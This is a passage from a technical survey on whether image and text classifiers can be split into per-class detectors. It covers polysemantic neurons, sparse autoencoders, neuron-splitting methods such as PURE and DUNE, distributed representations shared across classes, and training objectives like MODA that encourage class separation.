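Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions that produced its highest 0.5% of activations. They then searched for the logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that best matched those regions. After reading the formulas for 128 random units, they judged 40 of the units (31%) to be polysemantic. Another 28 had formulas whose concepts seemed unrelated but shared a visual feature. For example, a unit whose formula combined cradles, buses and fire escapes turned out to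 detect vertical rails. Judging by the words alone would have added these 28 units to the polysemantic group and raised its share to 53%.

The highest activations are only part of a unit's behaviour. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. They again inspected 128 units of a ResNet-18, and counted a unit as clean only if the formulas for all five ranges were related. About 85% of the units failed this test. One responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. They call the judgement subjective, and the weakest activations seem to carry little meaning, since in the lowest range 93% of units got the kind of label that the method also gives to an untrained network. Still, a ranking by mean activation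 uses the whole range, so the 31% figure probably understates the problem for splitting.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) give the lowest estimate in *PURE*. For every channel in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and cropped them to the relevant part. They measured how similar the crops were using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. For a few hundred of the 2,048 channels, splitting the crops in two produced much more uniform groups, which suggests that each of these channels has two meanings. CLIP doesn't always split the crops sensibly. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes, but CLIP separated its toy windmills from its dog ears.

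Later layers may have more neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, report this for the last two stages of a ResNet-50. Their index multiplies three scores: how clearly a channel's top 50 image patches form groups, how well the groups match class labels, and how easily each group can be named. They compare each score with what chance would produce, but the comparison for the first score doesn't work as described, because rotating all the data points together leaves every distance unchanged. The "chance" grouping is therefore exactly as clear as the real one. The second score also favours later layers, whose neurons respond to things closer to whole classes. The trend is plausible but needs better evidence.

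High scores on tests with people make neurons look clearer than they are. In earlier studies, participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with middling ones that should reveal almost nothing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could often eliminate the wrong picture without understanding the unit.

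### Sparse autoencoders

The most common remedy is to stop using neurons as the parts and use feature directions instead. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that learns these directions from a layer's activations. In the widely used TopK version, it works as follows:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the list of the layer's activations. The encoder W_enc converts it into a much longer list of feature activations, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. The decoder W_dec uses those few features to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Colin and colleagues used 7,680 features for layers of 768 neurons, with at most 38 active for each small patch of the picture.

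Limiting how many features can be active separates the meanings. In the h and g example, a cat is (1, 0) and a car is (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature per neuron would need two active features to describe a car. If only one can be active, the autoencoder has to learn a cat feature with direction (1, 0) and a separate car feature with direction (1, 1). Each picture then activates only the feature for what it shows.

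In vision transformers, people find these features clearer than neurons. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues sampled a mixture of 640 features and neurons from each layer and rated them without knowing which was which. They and 16 people from outside the field rated the features higher in every layer. The middle layers, which had features for things like vanishing points and the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to the network with the cat and car neuron and finds features in that neuron's layer that seem specific to single species. Training each autoencoder took about a billion activation vectors.

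Clearer features can still be hard to interpret, however. Colin and colleagues analysed answers from 377 people who studied features of six vision transformers. The tasks included clicking where a feature should be active in a new picture and describing the feature in words. In the clicking task, where guessing scores 50, an ordinary supervised transformer scored 86 and DINOv2, a network trained without labels, scored 71. Yet people gave their highest confidence ratings when describing DINOv2's features, so they can feel sure of an explanation that is wrong.

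The main technical drawback is that the reconstruction is never exact. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) tested a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, and it recovered 88.6% of the variation in the activations. Running the classifier on the autoencoder's output lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 82.2%. This loss occurs before any features are removed, and it is larger than GradSplitter's average loss for splitting an entire small network.

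The list of features isn't fixed either. A larger dictionary can split a feature for dog faces into features for single breeds, so there is no natural point at which the list is complete. *SALVE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points each learned a distinct set of features. A mask that lists the features for cats is therefore valid for only one autoencoder.

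### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Another approach keeps the neuron but separates the causes of its activity. If cats and cars activate h through different neurons in the previous layer, those inputs reveal which meaning is active. Dreyer and colleagues built PURE on this idea:

1. Collect the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most.
2. For each picture, calculate how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of h with respect to it.
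3. Group the pictures with similar contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron with one meaning.
4. For a new picture, calculate the contributions again and assign the picture to the nearest group.

This method separated the pictures that activate one ResNet-50 neuron into printed letters and orcas. A cat detector could count h only when the picture belongs to the cat group. But the network stays the same, and sorting each new picture requires part of a backward pass. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, and two groups aren't enough for a neuron with three meanings.

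Recent methods split the weights, which creates real units that someone can keep or delete. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, look for channels that matter to two classes but receive different inputs for each. One ResNet-50 channel, for example, responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. They make two copies of the channel and delete from each copy the inputs that mainly serve the other class. Both copies still contain the shared inputs, so they subtract a third channel with only those inputs to restore the original total. The new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original channel's activation on pictures of their own class, and −9% and −21% on pictures of the other class. The method handles two meanings at a time and needs class labels to find them.

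DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs no labels and chooses the number of parts automatically. It groups the inputs' contributions much as PURE does, then divides each incoming weight among the new subunits. If an input clearly matters more to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share it equally. Suppose h has three inputs, which detect whiskers, chrome and edges.

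| Input | Weight in h | Weight in h_cat | Weight in h_car | Value on a cat | Value on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chrome | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Edges | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

h is 1.0 for both pictures. But h_cat is 0.95 on the cat and 0.05 on the car, so a cat detector that keeps h_cat and drops g works almost perfectly. h_cat and g always add up to h (before its activation function), so splitting h doesn't change the full network's output.

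Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with autoencoders on DINOv2, giving most methods eight times as many units as the original layer. In the table, "coherence" is how similar the pictures that most activate a unit are to one another, and "recovered" is the share of variation in the activations that the method preserves.

| Method | Coherence | ImageNet accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
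| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |

The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructs the activations almost exactly, but its features are less coherent than the original neurons. DUNE avoids this trade-off, and its subunits varied less between repeated runs than the autoencoders' features did. But it works only on fully connected layers and on convolutions with 1 by 1 filters. It also treats every neuron separately, so many subunits may represent the same thing. Most subunits are slightly active on every picture, so it is less obvious which to remove.

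More importantly for splitting, DUNE is exact only while all the parts are present. A cat detector keeps only some of them, and those are not guaranteed to give the right cat score. In the closest test so far, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits for one object, such as a cake, in a captioning network and checked whether the caption omitted the cake but still mentioned everything else. Captions kept more of the other objects with DUNE than with the original neurons or the autoencoders. This is encouraging, though removing one object from a caption is easier than building a detector that works without the rest of the network.

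### Ranking features instead of neurons

Ranking features by class works in the h and g example. The cat feature is active on cats and the car feature on cars, so a cat detector keeps only the cat feature and gives a car a score of 0.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that this also holds in real networks. In three vision transformers, they kept only the units with the largest estimated effect on a class score and replaced the rest with typical values. They then measured the percentage of the score that remained, averaged over different numbers of units kept.

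| Units kept | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons with the largest effect | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features with the largest effect | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features are clearly better parts than neurons here, especially in CLIP, where the best neurons did little better than random ones. Some of the gain comes from a correction for noisy gradients. Without it, the features scored 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%. The test measures whether the score for a class is preserved, but a good detector also has to reject pictures of everything else.

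Kim and colleagues ranked features by their effect on the class score. Ranking them by activity could again select some that lower the score, because even a feature with a single meaning can count against the class. The results of Melander and colleagues suggested the same for groups of channels. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies a model that processes both images and text, also finds negative evidence in features. It approximates the direction that distinguishes one ImageNet class from another by adding autoencoder features that are active on the first class and subtracting features that are active on the second. About 20 features were enough to steer the model nearly as well as the original direction.

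A class rarely corresponds to a single feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests eight features that matter to an aircraft classifier. Suppressing any one of them across the whole picture lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and never changed the predicted class in the 50 pictures that activated the feature most. When SALVE suppressed each class's dominant feature, some classes were affected much less than others. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), the best autoencoder gave an ImageNet accuracy of 10.9% with one feature on, 60.0% with 50, and 65.1% with all 49,152. A few dozen features can therefore give most of the accuracy, but a detector made from a class's single best feature would fail.

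Cutting out a single feature is also hard in practice. In the example, the encoder calculates the cat feature by subtracting g from h, so the detector still needs both neurons. In a real network, the encoder takes input from every neuron in the layer. An autoencoder with 7,680 features for 768 neurons adds about 11.8 million weights, and the layers before it must stay. Ranking features can produce a short, accurate list of what the network uses to recognise cats, but it doesn't produce a smaller network that recognises them. Even a feature with only one meaning, such as fur, can serve several classes.

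## Classes that share most of their neurons

A classifier can be hard to split even if each of its neurons responds to only one kind of thing. If a neuron detects only fur, the classifier may use it to recognize cats, dogs, horses and bears. The information about cats then lies in a pattern over many neurons, most of which are also used for other classes. This is called a *distributed representation*, and splitting neurons by meaning doesn't remove it.

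### One meaning, many classes

Suppose a layer has five units with one clear meaning each, and four classes activate them as follows.

| Class | Fur | Whiskers | Hooves | Wheels | Cargo bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of these units is polysemantic, but deleting the fur unit to stop the network from recognizing cats would also make it worse at recognizing horses. Ranking units by activity would leave the cargo-bed unit out of the car detector, which then couldn't reject trucks.

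Sharing lets a layer represent far more classes. If each class has a unit of its own, 20 units can represent 20 classes. If each class activates five of the 20 units, the number of possible patterns is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 15,504.

Each of the 20 units is in a quarter of these five-unit patterns, or 3,876. A class score can still pick out a single pattern if its five units have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. The score is then 5 for that pattern and at most 4 for any other. Classes can therefore share units and still have small detectors, since each detector needs only five units. But 75 other patterns share four of those five units and score 4, so the detector separates them from its own pattern by a margin of only 1.

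A network with fewer classes can use patterns that are further apart. With 21 units, for example, each of 21 classes can have five units, with any two classes sharing exactly one. A picture's own class then scores 5 and every other class scores 1, and the right class still wins if three of its five units fail. With one unit per class, the network can no longer recognise a class if its unit fails. Training may therefore favour sharing even when there are enough units for every class to have its own.

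### How many filters a class needs

Researchers studied this question before anyone tried to split classifiers by class. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face, a "grandmother cell". In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for an equivalent in the 2012 network AlexNet. They took photographs of 20 object classes from PASCAL VOC, cropped each to a single object, and recorded the highest activation of each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer.

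A grandmother cell for cats would have to be active on nearly all cats and almost nothing else. Agrawal and colleagues found filters that came close for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. Gale and colleagues later applied stricter tests to AlexNet and found no grandmother cells. To count how many filters each class needs, Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 activations, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table shows how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the full classifier's performance for some classes.

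| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median for 90% was 40 filters. Over all 20 classes, the 50% column adds up to 191, fewer than the layer's 256 filters, so every class could in principle reach half its performance with filters of its own. The 90% column adds up to 970. Only certain set sizes were tested, so the true total could be lower, but it is at least 785. The classes must therefore share filters to get near full performance, with each filter serving three or four classes on average. The ranking may not find the smallest possible sets, but the sets would have to be much smaller to avoid sharing.

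Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important filters of each class and reported little overlap, though related classes shared more. But the lists for the 20 classes have 1,000 entries in total and there are only 256 filters, so pairs of lists must share an average of at least 15% of their filters. Lists chosen at random would share 19.5% on average. An average overlap close to these figures is therefore poor evidence that the classes use separate filters.

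They also tested whether the strength of an activation matters by replacing every positive value with 1. In the last hidden layer, this lowered average precision on whole photographs only slightly, from 74.1% to 73.7%. A classifier can therefore rely almost entirely on which units are active, as in the counting example. This supports counting how often a unit is active, as Ngo and colleagues do, rather than averaging how strongly it responds.

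These figures come from a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, many of which are narrower than those in PASCAL. ImageNet has dozens of bird species, which probably explains why "bird" needs many filters. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the network further on PASCAL, the median number of units needed for 90% in the last hidden layer fell from 36 to about 8. In the last convolutional layer, the average number of filters fell only from 48.5 to 41.5. Some of the sharing therefore depends on which classes the network learned, especially in the layers near the output.

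### Neurons that divide the pictures in half

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, studied how training pushes the activity of individual neurons. They used a small network for handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. At 2,350 points during training, they recorded whether more activity from a neuron would raise or lower the loss on each of 30,000 images. For the six neurons whose results they plot, the direction of this effect never changed for most images. These images fell into two groups of nearly equal size, one where more activity would lower the loss and one where it would raise it. Each of these neurons was thus trained like a small yes-or-no classifier that separates the two groups.

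This is not what a neuron dedicated to one digit would do. In the last hidden layer, with the usual cross-entropy loss L, the effect of a neuron's activation a on an image of class c is

∂L/∂a = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_c,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and wₖ is the neuron's weight to that class's score. More activity helps if w_c is above the weighted average. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 to the score for the digit 7 and −0.1 to the other nine, and all ten probabilities are equal. The average weight is 0.01, so more activity helps with 7s and hurts with everything else, which gives a split of about 10% to 90%. An even split means that the neuron's weights favour about half of the images.

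If every neuron split the classes in half, a few neurons would be enough to identify all of them. Four on-or-off neurons have 16 patterns, enough to tell 16 classes apart, but with every pattern in use, a detector for any one class needs all four neurons. A detector can be smaller when its class activates fewer units. In the code with five active units out of 20, a detector could ignore the other 15.

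Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer call their evidence preliminary. Their two halves are sets of images, and images of the same digit can fall in both. The neurons also did not fully separate the halves. Neurons with a ReLU separated the images that activated them much better than they separated the other images, so in practice each may work on a smaller set of images.

### Separate weights between shared units

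Two classes can share a unit without sharing all its weights. A unit that detects fur, for example, feeds both the cat score and the horse score, but through different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore trained masks over individual weights, and found that the weights used by different classes were surprisingly separate.

They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, froze its weights and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for all ten classes. Then they left out one class, such as aeroplanes, and learned a new mask on the other nine. A penalty on the mask's size removed weights that these nine classes did not need. The last layer kept its original mask, so any loss of accuracy on aeroplanes had to come from changes in the earlier layers.

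Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network with four convolutional layers, and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110 that had been 93% accurate. The other classes lost little. Without their own weights, aeroplanes were mistaken for birds and ships, which suggests that the three classes still shared a response to the blue backgrounds they tend to have. Removing the weights specific to either cats or dogs improved accuracy on the other.

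These drops in accuracy don't show how many weights only one class uses. Two masks could be 95% identical and still differ in the few weights that matter most for aeroplanes. Also, if the training loss still included the aeroplane score, the search would lower the loss by suppressing that score, because none of its pictures were labelled "aeroplane". It might then remove weights that also helped other classes a little, and the drop in accuracy would overstate how many weights only aeroplanes used.

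Csordás and colleagues checked whether their masks created new behaviour by masking only half of a network's layers. If the masked layers had learned to work differently, they should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones and accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it usually fell only slightly. Repeated searches for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes also found nearly the same weights, with an average Jaccard index of 93%. These results are better evidence than most mask searches offer that the weights belonged to the trained network, but they do not include a comparison with a random network.

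Their experiments with arithmetic suggest that networks don't always share parts even when they could. They trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One addition circuit could have calculated both, but the networks learned a separate one for each. When they removed the weights needed for the first sum, a fully connected network still got 94% of the second sums right. Tasks with the same inputs and outputs, as image classes have, shared more weights, especially in the first and last layers. Small networks also shared more than large ones. How much classes share may therefore depend partly on the network's spare capacity.

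### Related classes fail together

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, removed whole neurons from a vision transformer, ViT-Base, trained on CIFAR-100. This data set arranges its hundred classes into 20 groups, such as insects, fish and people. For each group, they compared a neuron's average activity on the group with its average on all pictures, and removed the neurons with the highest ratios until accuracy on the group had fallen by half. (Their printed formula has the ratio the other way round, which would select the neurons least active on the group, so it is presumably a mistake.)

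Removing the neurons for one group also lowered accuracy on groups that look similar. Removing those for insects harmed other invertebrates, and fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed enough neurons to cut a group's accuracy by 80%, the damage to other groups became much less selective. They suggest this happened because they did not alter the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture. Those layers may carry so much information about a group that disabling it requires removing many neurons that other groups also use.

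The damage was asymmetric, possibly because some groups use more neurons than others. Suppose fish use 100 neurons and reptiles use 400, and they share 80. Removing the reptile neurons takes away 80% of the fish neurons, but removing the fish neurons takes away only 20% of the reptile neurons. A Jaccard index doesn't capture this difference, because it is 80/420, or 19%, in both directions. Pochinkov and colleagues instead divide the number of shared neurons by the number selected for one group.

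The researchers also selected neurons in an untrained transformer with random weights. The pattern of overlaps was quite similar to the trained model's, although training reduced the most extreme overlaps and brought groups such as the two kinds of vehicle closer together. Similar pictures produce similar activity even in a random network, so two classes can appear to share neurons just because their pictures look alike. The comparison used only one random network, but it shows why a measured overlap needs a baseline.

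### A test at the border between classes

Classes that share most of their neurons are harder to split into separate detectors. Lee and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for a successful split and tested whether real networks can meet them.

They reject test accuracy as a measure because it hides changes in difficult cases. Suppose a composed classifier disagrees with the original only among the 20% of pictures closest to a border between classes, and on 21% of those. The two would still agree on about 96% of all pictures. Accuracy may not change at all if the composed classifier corrects as many mistakes as it introduces.

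The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs for which the two highest class scores are equal. Write ŷ(x) for the original network's answer and ŷ′(x) for the composed classifier's. The disagreement near the boundary is

Dis = Pr[ŷ′(x) ≠ ŷ(x), given that x is near the boundary].

Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an image to a large network's decision boundary, so Lee and colleagues use the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores. They count the 20% of test examples with the smallest margins as near the boundary. A split passes if Dis is at most ε = 0.1, no two detectors have a Jaccard index above γ = 0.5, and every detector has lost at least 30% of its units (η = 0.3).

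The overlap condition is fairly lenient. Two detectors that each keep half of the network can share two thirds of their neurons and still meet it.

The search for such a split starts with a complete copy of the network for each class. Lee and colleagues then make training examples close to the boundary between classes. They alter a picture just enough to change the network's answer, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the original and the altered version. If the midpoint gets the same answer as the original, it replaces the original; otherwise it replaces the altered version. Ten rounds shrink the distance between the two to about a thousandth of what it was.

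Next, the search learns a mask over each copy's units while the weights stay frozen. The loss combines accuracy on ordinary and boundary examples with a penalty on size, and the usual target is to remove half the units. The generated examples serve only to train the masks, and the final test uses ordinary low-margin examples.

### One pass in four

Lee and colleagues tested four combinations of network and task. BERT-small, a small language transformer, sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 types (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four topics (AG News). ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, classified CIFAR-10 images.

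| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | 0.052 | 0.363 | Pass |
| BERT-small, AG News | 0.213 | 0.395 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Above 0.1 | 0.5 or less | Fail |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | Above 0.1 | 0.5 or less | Fail |

In their results tables, Lee and colleagues give only passes and failures for the image classifiers. They describe the ResNet's disagreement as consistently high and DeiT's as lower but still over the limit. Without exact numbers, readers can't tell whether DeiT failed at 0.11 or 0.40, but Lee and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so others can measure it. They also tried masks over single weights, which could preserve the answers near the boundary only when the detectors were almost identical. Changing the number of units removed or the starting masks did not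 help.

Even the successful split had weak detectors. On DBPedia-14, the disagreement of single detectors with the original ranged from 0.017 to 0.507, with a median of about 0.07. The worst detector differed from the original on half of the difficult examples, but the composed 14-class classifier still worked because the other detectors compensated for it. That detector would be much less reliable if used alone or moved to another network.

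Lee and colleagues also compared their masks with pruning methods, which reduce a network's size but aren't designed to separate its classes. One, Wanda, scores each weight by its size and the activity of its input. Another scores units by mutual information, which measures how much information their activity gives about the label. The table gives the results on DBPedia-14 with half of the network removed.

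| Method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, equal starting values | 0.052 | 0.363 |
| Learned masks, starting values based on weight size | 0.127 | 0.922 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 |
| Mutual information, whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Wanda's masks over single weights preserved the original answers best, but the 14 detectors were practically the same subnetwork. Ranking whole units changed many answers and still produced similar detectors. Lee and colleagues explain that these methods select units that matter to the whole network rather than units that distinguish the classes. Ranking by mean activation risks the same problem, as in the earlier example of unit n1.

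### Representation or method

Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a network can be split depends on its representation, not on the splitting method. In their view, BERT stores information about each class in a few specific units, while image classifiers spread it across shared ones. Other evidence supports the claim about image classifiers. AlexNet's filters each had to serve several PASCAL classes, and Andrade and Konkle's circuits for ImageNet classes mostly used very similar weights. But Lee and colleagues' experiment is too small to establish a difference between types of network, and some of its results suggest that the splitting method matters.

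BERT-small failed on AG News, where its disagreement was twice the limit. The summary by type of network counts BERT as a success because of its result on DBPedia-14. Lee and colleagues suggest that each detector has to cover a broader range of meanings on AG News, which has only four classes, but they acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways. Only one of the four combinations of network and task succeeded, so the task could explain the success just as well as the type of network. Both image classifiers used the same ten classes, so the results don't show how either would do on another data set.

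DBPedia-14 is also easy. Models like BERT usually classify about 99% of its examples correctly, compared with about 94% on AG News. If all the mistakes fell in the 20% of examples with the smallest margins, they would make up 5% of that group on DBPedia-14 but 30% on AG News. The same 20% cut-off may therefore select fairly clear examples on DBPedia-14 and ambiguous ones on AG News. A split could pass on DBPedia-14 partly because the test examples lie further from the boundary.

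The margin is also an imperfect measure of distance to the boundary. If a small change to a picture can shrink the gap between its top two scores at a rate of 3 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.3 puts the boundary about 0.1 away. If the rate is only 0.1, a smaller margin of 0.1 puts it about 1 away. The test also covers only ordinary pictures, while much of the boundary runs through inputs that don't look like photographs.

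The low overlap on DBPedia-14 is weaker evidence of class-specific units than it seems. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their Jaccard index is about 0.33. The largest value among the learned detectors was 0.363, so random masks would also pass the overlap condition, although they would probably fail the one on disagreement. Fourteen detectors that each contain half the units can't have an average index below 0.30, because each unit appears in seven of them on average. If many units carry the same information, separate searches may have selected different copies of it.

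Changing the starting values also affected overlap, raising the largest from 0.363 to 0.922 with the same network, task and number of units removed. Overlap therefore depends on which of several possible detectors the search finds, and isn't a fixed property of the representation. The same was true when Kingetsu and colleagues rewarded their detectors for sharing weights.

Lee and colleagues align the ResNet's masks across skip connections only after learning them, which puts the ResNet at a further disadvantage. The alignment can remove channels a detector relies on or restore channels that its learned mask had removed. DeiT does not have this problem, and its disagreement was lower. The ResNet's failure may therefore come partly from how its layers are connected rather than from how it represents classes. Learning one mask for all the linked channels from the start would help distinguish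 these explanations.

Other methods might also do better than that of Lee and colleagues, who froze the weights and did not train an output stage. Qi and colleagues' GradSplitter does train one, and it lost only about one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nobody has tested its detectors near the boundary. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found that vision and language models often solve parts of a larger task in separate subnetworks, though parts of a task are not the same as classes.

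The fixed limits reduce differences of degree to pass or fail. The AG News split would have passed with ε at 0.25 instead of 0.1. A curve showing how disagreement grows as the detectors become smaller and more distinct would be more informative, and would also show how close image classifiers are to the limit.

Training can also change how much classes share in networks of the same design. In Csordás and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, removing a class's own weights did more damage if the network had been trained with dropout. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout left less class information in single units. These findings can both hold because a class may have its own connections between units that it shares. *Adversarial training*, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it, seems to increase sharing. *Understanding adversarial robustness of deep neural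 networks* reports that robust networks rely on a wider range of neurons than easily fooled ones, which rely mostly on a small set. The ResNet-34 and DeiT-small that Lee and colleagues tested may therefore be harder or easier to split than other networks with the same layers.

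## Training a network so that it separates by class

A network can be trained so that different classes use different units, and then split with a simple rule. Without such training, how much the classes share units depends on how training happened to turn out. On small photographs in ten classes, training for separation has produced detectors that have less than a tenth of the network's weights and work together without retraining. On larger photographs in a hundred classes, the detectors still share most of their weights.

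Qi and colleagues distinguish methods that make a network modular before, during and after training. A mixture-of-experts network, for example, has separate parts from the start and a router that sends each input to a few of them. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) trained the parts together with the mechanism that chooses between them. Such designs define the parts in advance, but not which classes each part handles. The methods below keep an ordinary network and mostly change its training objective.

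### Three terms added to the loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss L_ce, which depends only on the network's answers and not on which units produce them. The method of Ngo and colleagues, called MODA, adds three terms that depend on the activations:

L = L_ce + 1.0 · L_aff + 1.0 · L_dis + 0.3 · L_com.

MODA's three terms represent affinity within a class, dispersion between classes, and compactness. Each image produces one list of activations per layer. MODA computes each term in every layer and averages the results across layers.

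The affinity and dispersion terms compare these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

Suppose a layer has three units. One cat picture gives the activations (3, 4, 0), another cat gives (4, 3, 0), and a dog gives (0, 3, 4). The square root in the formula is 5 for each list, so the similarities are:

- the two cats: (3·4 + 4·3 + 0·0) / 25 = 0.96
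- the first cat and the dog: (3·0 + 4·3 + 0·4) / 25 = 0.48
- the second cat and the dog: (4·0 + 3·3 + 0·4) / 25 = 0.36

The affinity term is 1 minus the average similarity within a class, which is 0.04 for the cats. The dispersion term is the average similarity between classes, here 0.42. All of it comes from the second unit, which is active on both cats and dogs. If training reduces that unit's activation on dogs to zero, the dog's list becomes (0, 0, 4) and the dispersion term falls to zero.

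Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the products in the formula can't cancel. The similarity between a cat and a dog is therefore zero only if no unit is active on both. The dispersion term can reach zero only if the layer has at least one unit per class. VGG16's first two layers have 64 channels each, which is enough for ten classes but not for a hundred. The term also penalizes sharing units between classes, which is how 20 units could represent 15,504 classes in the earlier example.

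A unit with an activation of 0.01 barely affects cosine similarity, but a rule that counts non-zero activations includes it as active. The compactness term penalizes such small activations. It is the sum of a picture's activations in the layer, which is 7 for each picture in the example. Its gradient is the same for small and large activations, so it can push small ones all the way to zero, whereas the gradient of a penalty on the squares would shrink along with the activations. However, the network can also lower the sum without switching any units off, by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights.

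In practice, the compactness term matters less than the other two. Ngo and colleagues trained three kinds of network on five data sets with and without it. On average, adding the term removed a further 17.8% of the detectors' weights and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The detectors from VGG16 on CIFAR-10 were already down to 3.6% of the network without the term, and shrank to 2.7% with it.

The weights of the terms are a compromise between class separation and test accuracy. A higher weight on dispersion separated the classes further but lowered accuracy, and a higher weight on affinity had the opposite effect.

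### Splitting by how often a unit is active

After training, MODA splits the network using the 90% rule for how often a unit is active. A unit that meets this rule for several classes goes into the detector for each of those classes.

This rule would remove little from an ordinary network. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) tracked an ordinary VGG16 as it trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it used most of its filters for every picture.

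Each MODA detector outputs a single class score rather than a yes or no. When Ngo and colleagues merge the cat and dog detectors, the resulting classifier only has to distinguish cats from dogs. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether the cat detector alone can reject an image of a truck.

### Learning masks along with the weights

*Modularizing while Training* (MwT) has the same aim but controls the units through a small fully connected layer attached to each convolutional layer. For every picture, this added layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each filter, and the network multiplies the filter's channel by that number. A zero switches the filter off for that picture.

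The loss again favours similarity within a class and dissimilarity between classes, but it compares the masks instead of the activations. After training, MwT keeps the filters that the masks switched on for more than 90% of a class's pictures, then discards the extra layers.

Training VGG16 this way on CIFAR-10 produced detectors that each used 17% of the filters on average. Before splitting, the network was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.3% for an ordinary one. The ten detectors together used 94% of the filters, so each filter in use served an average of 1.8 classes.

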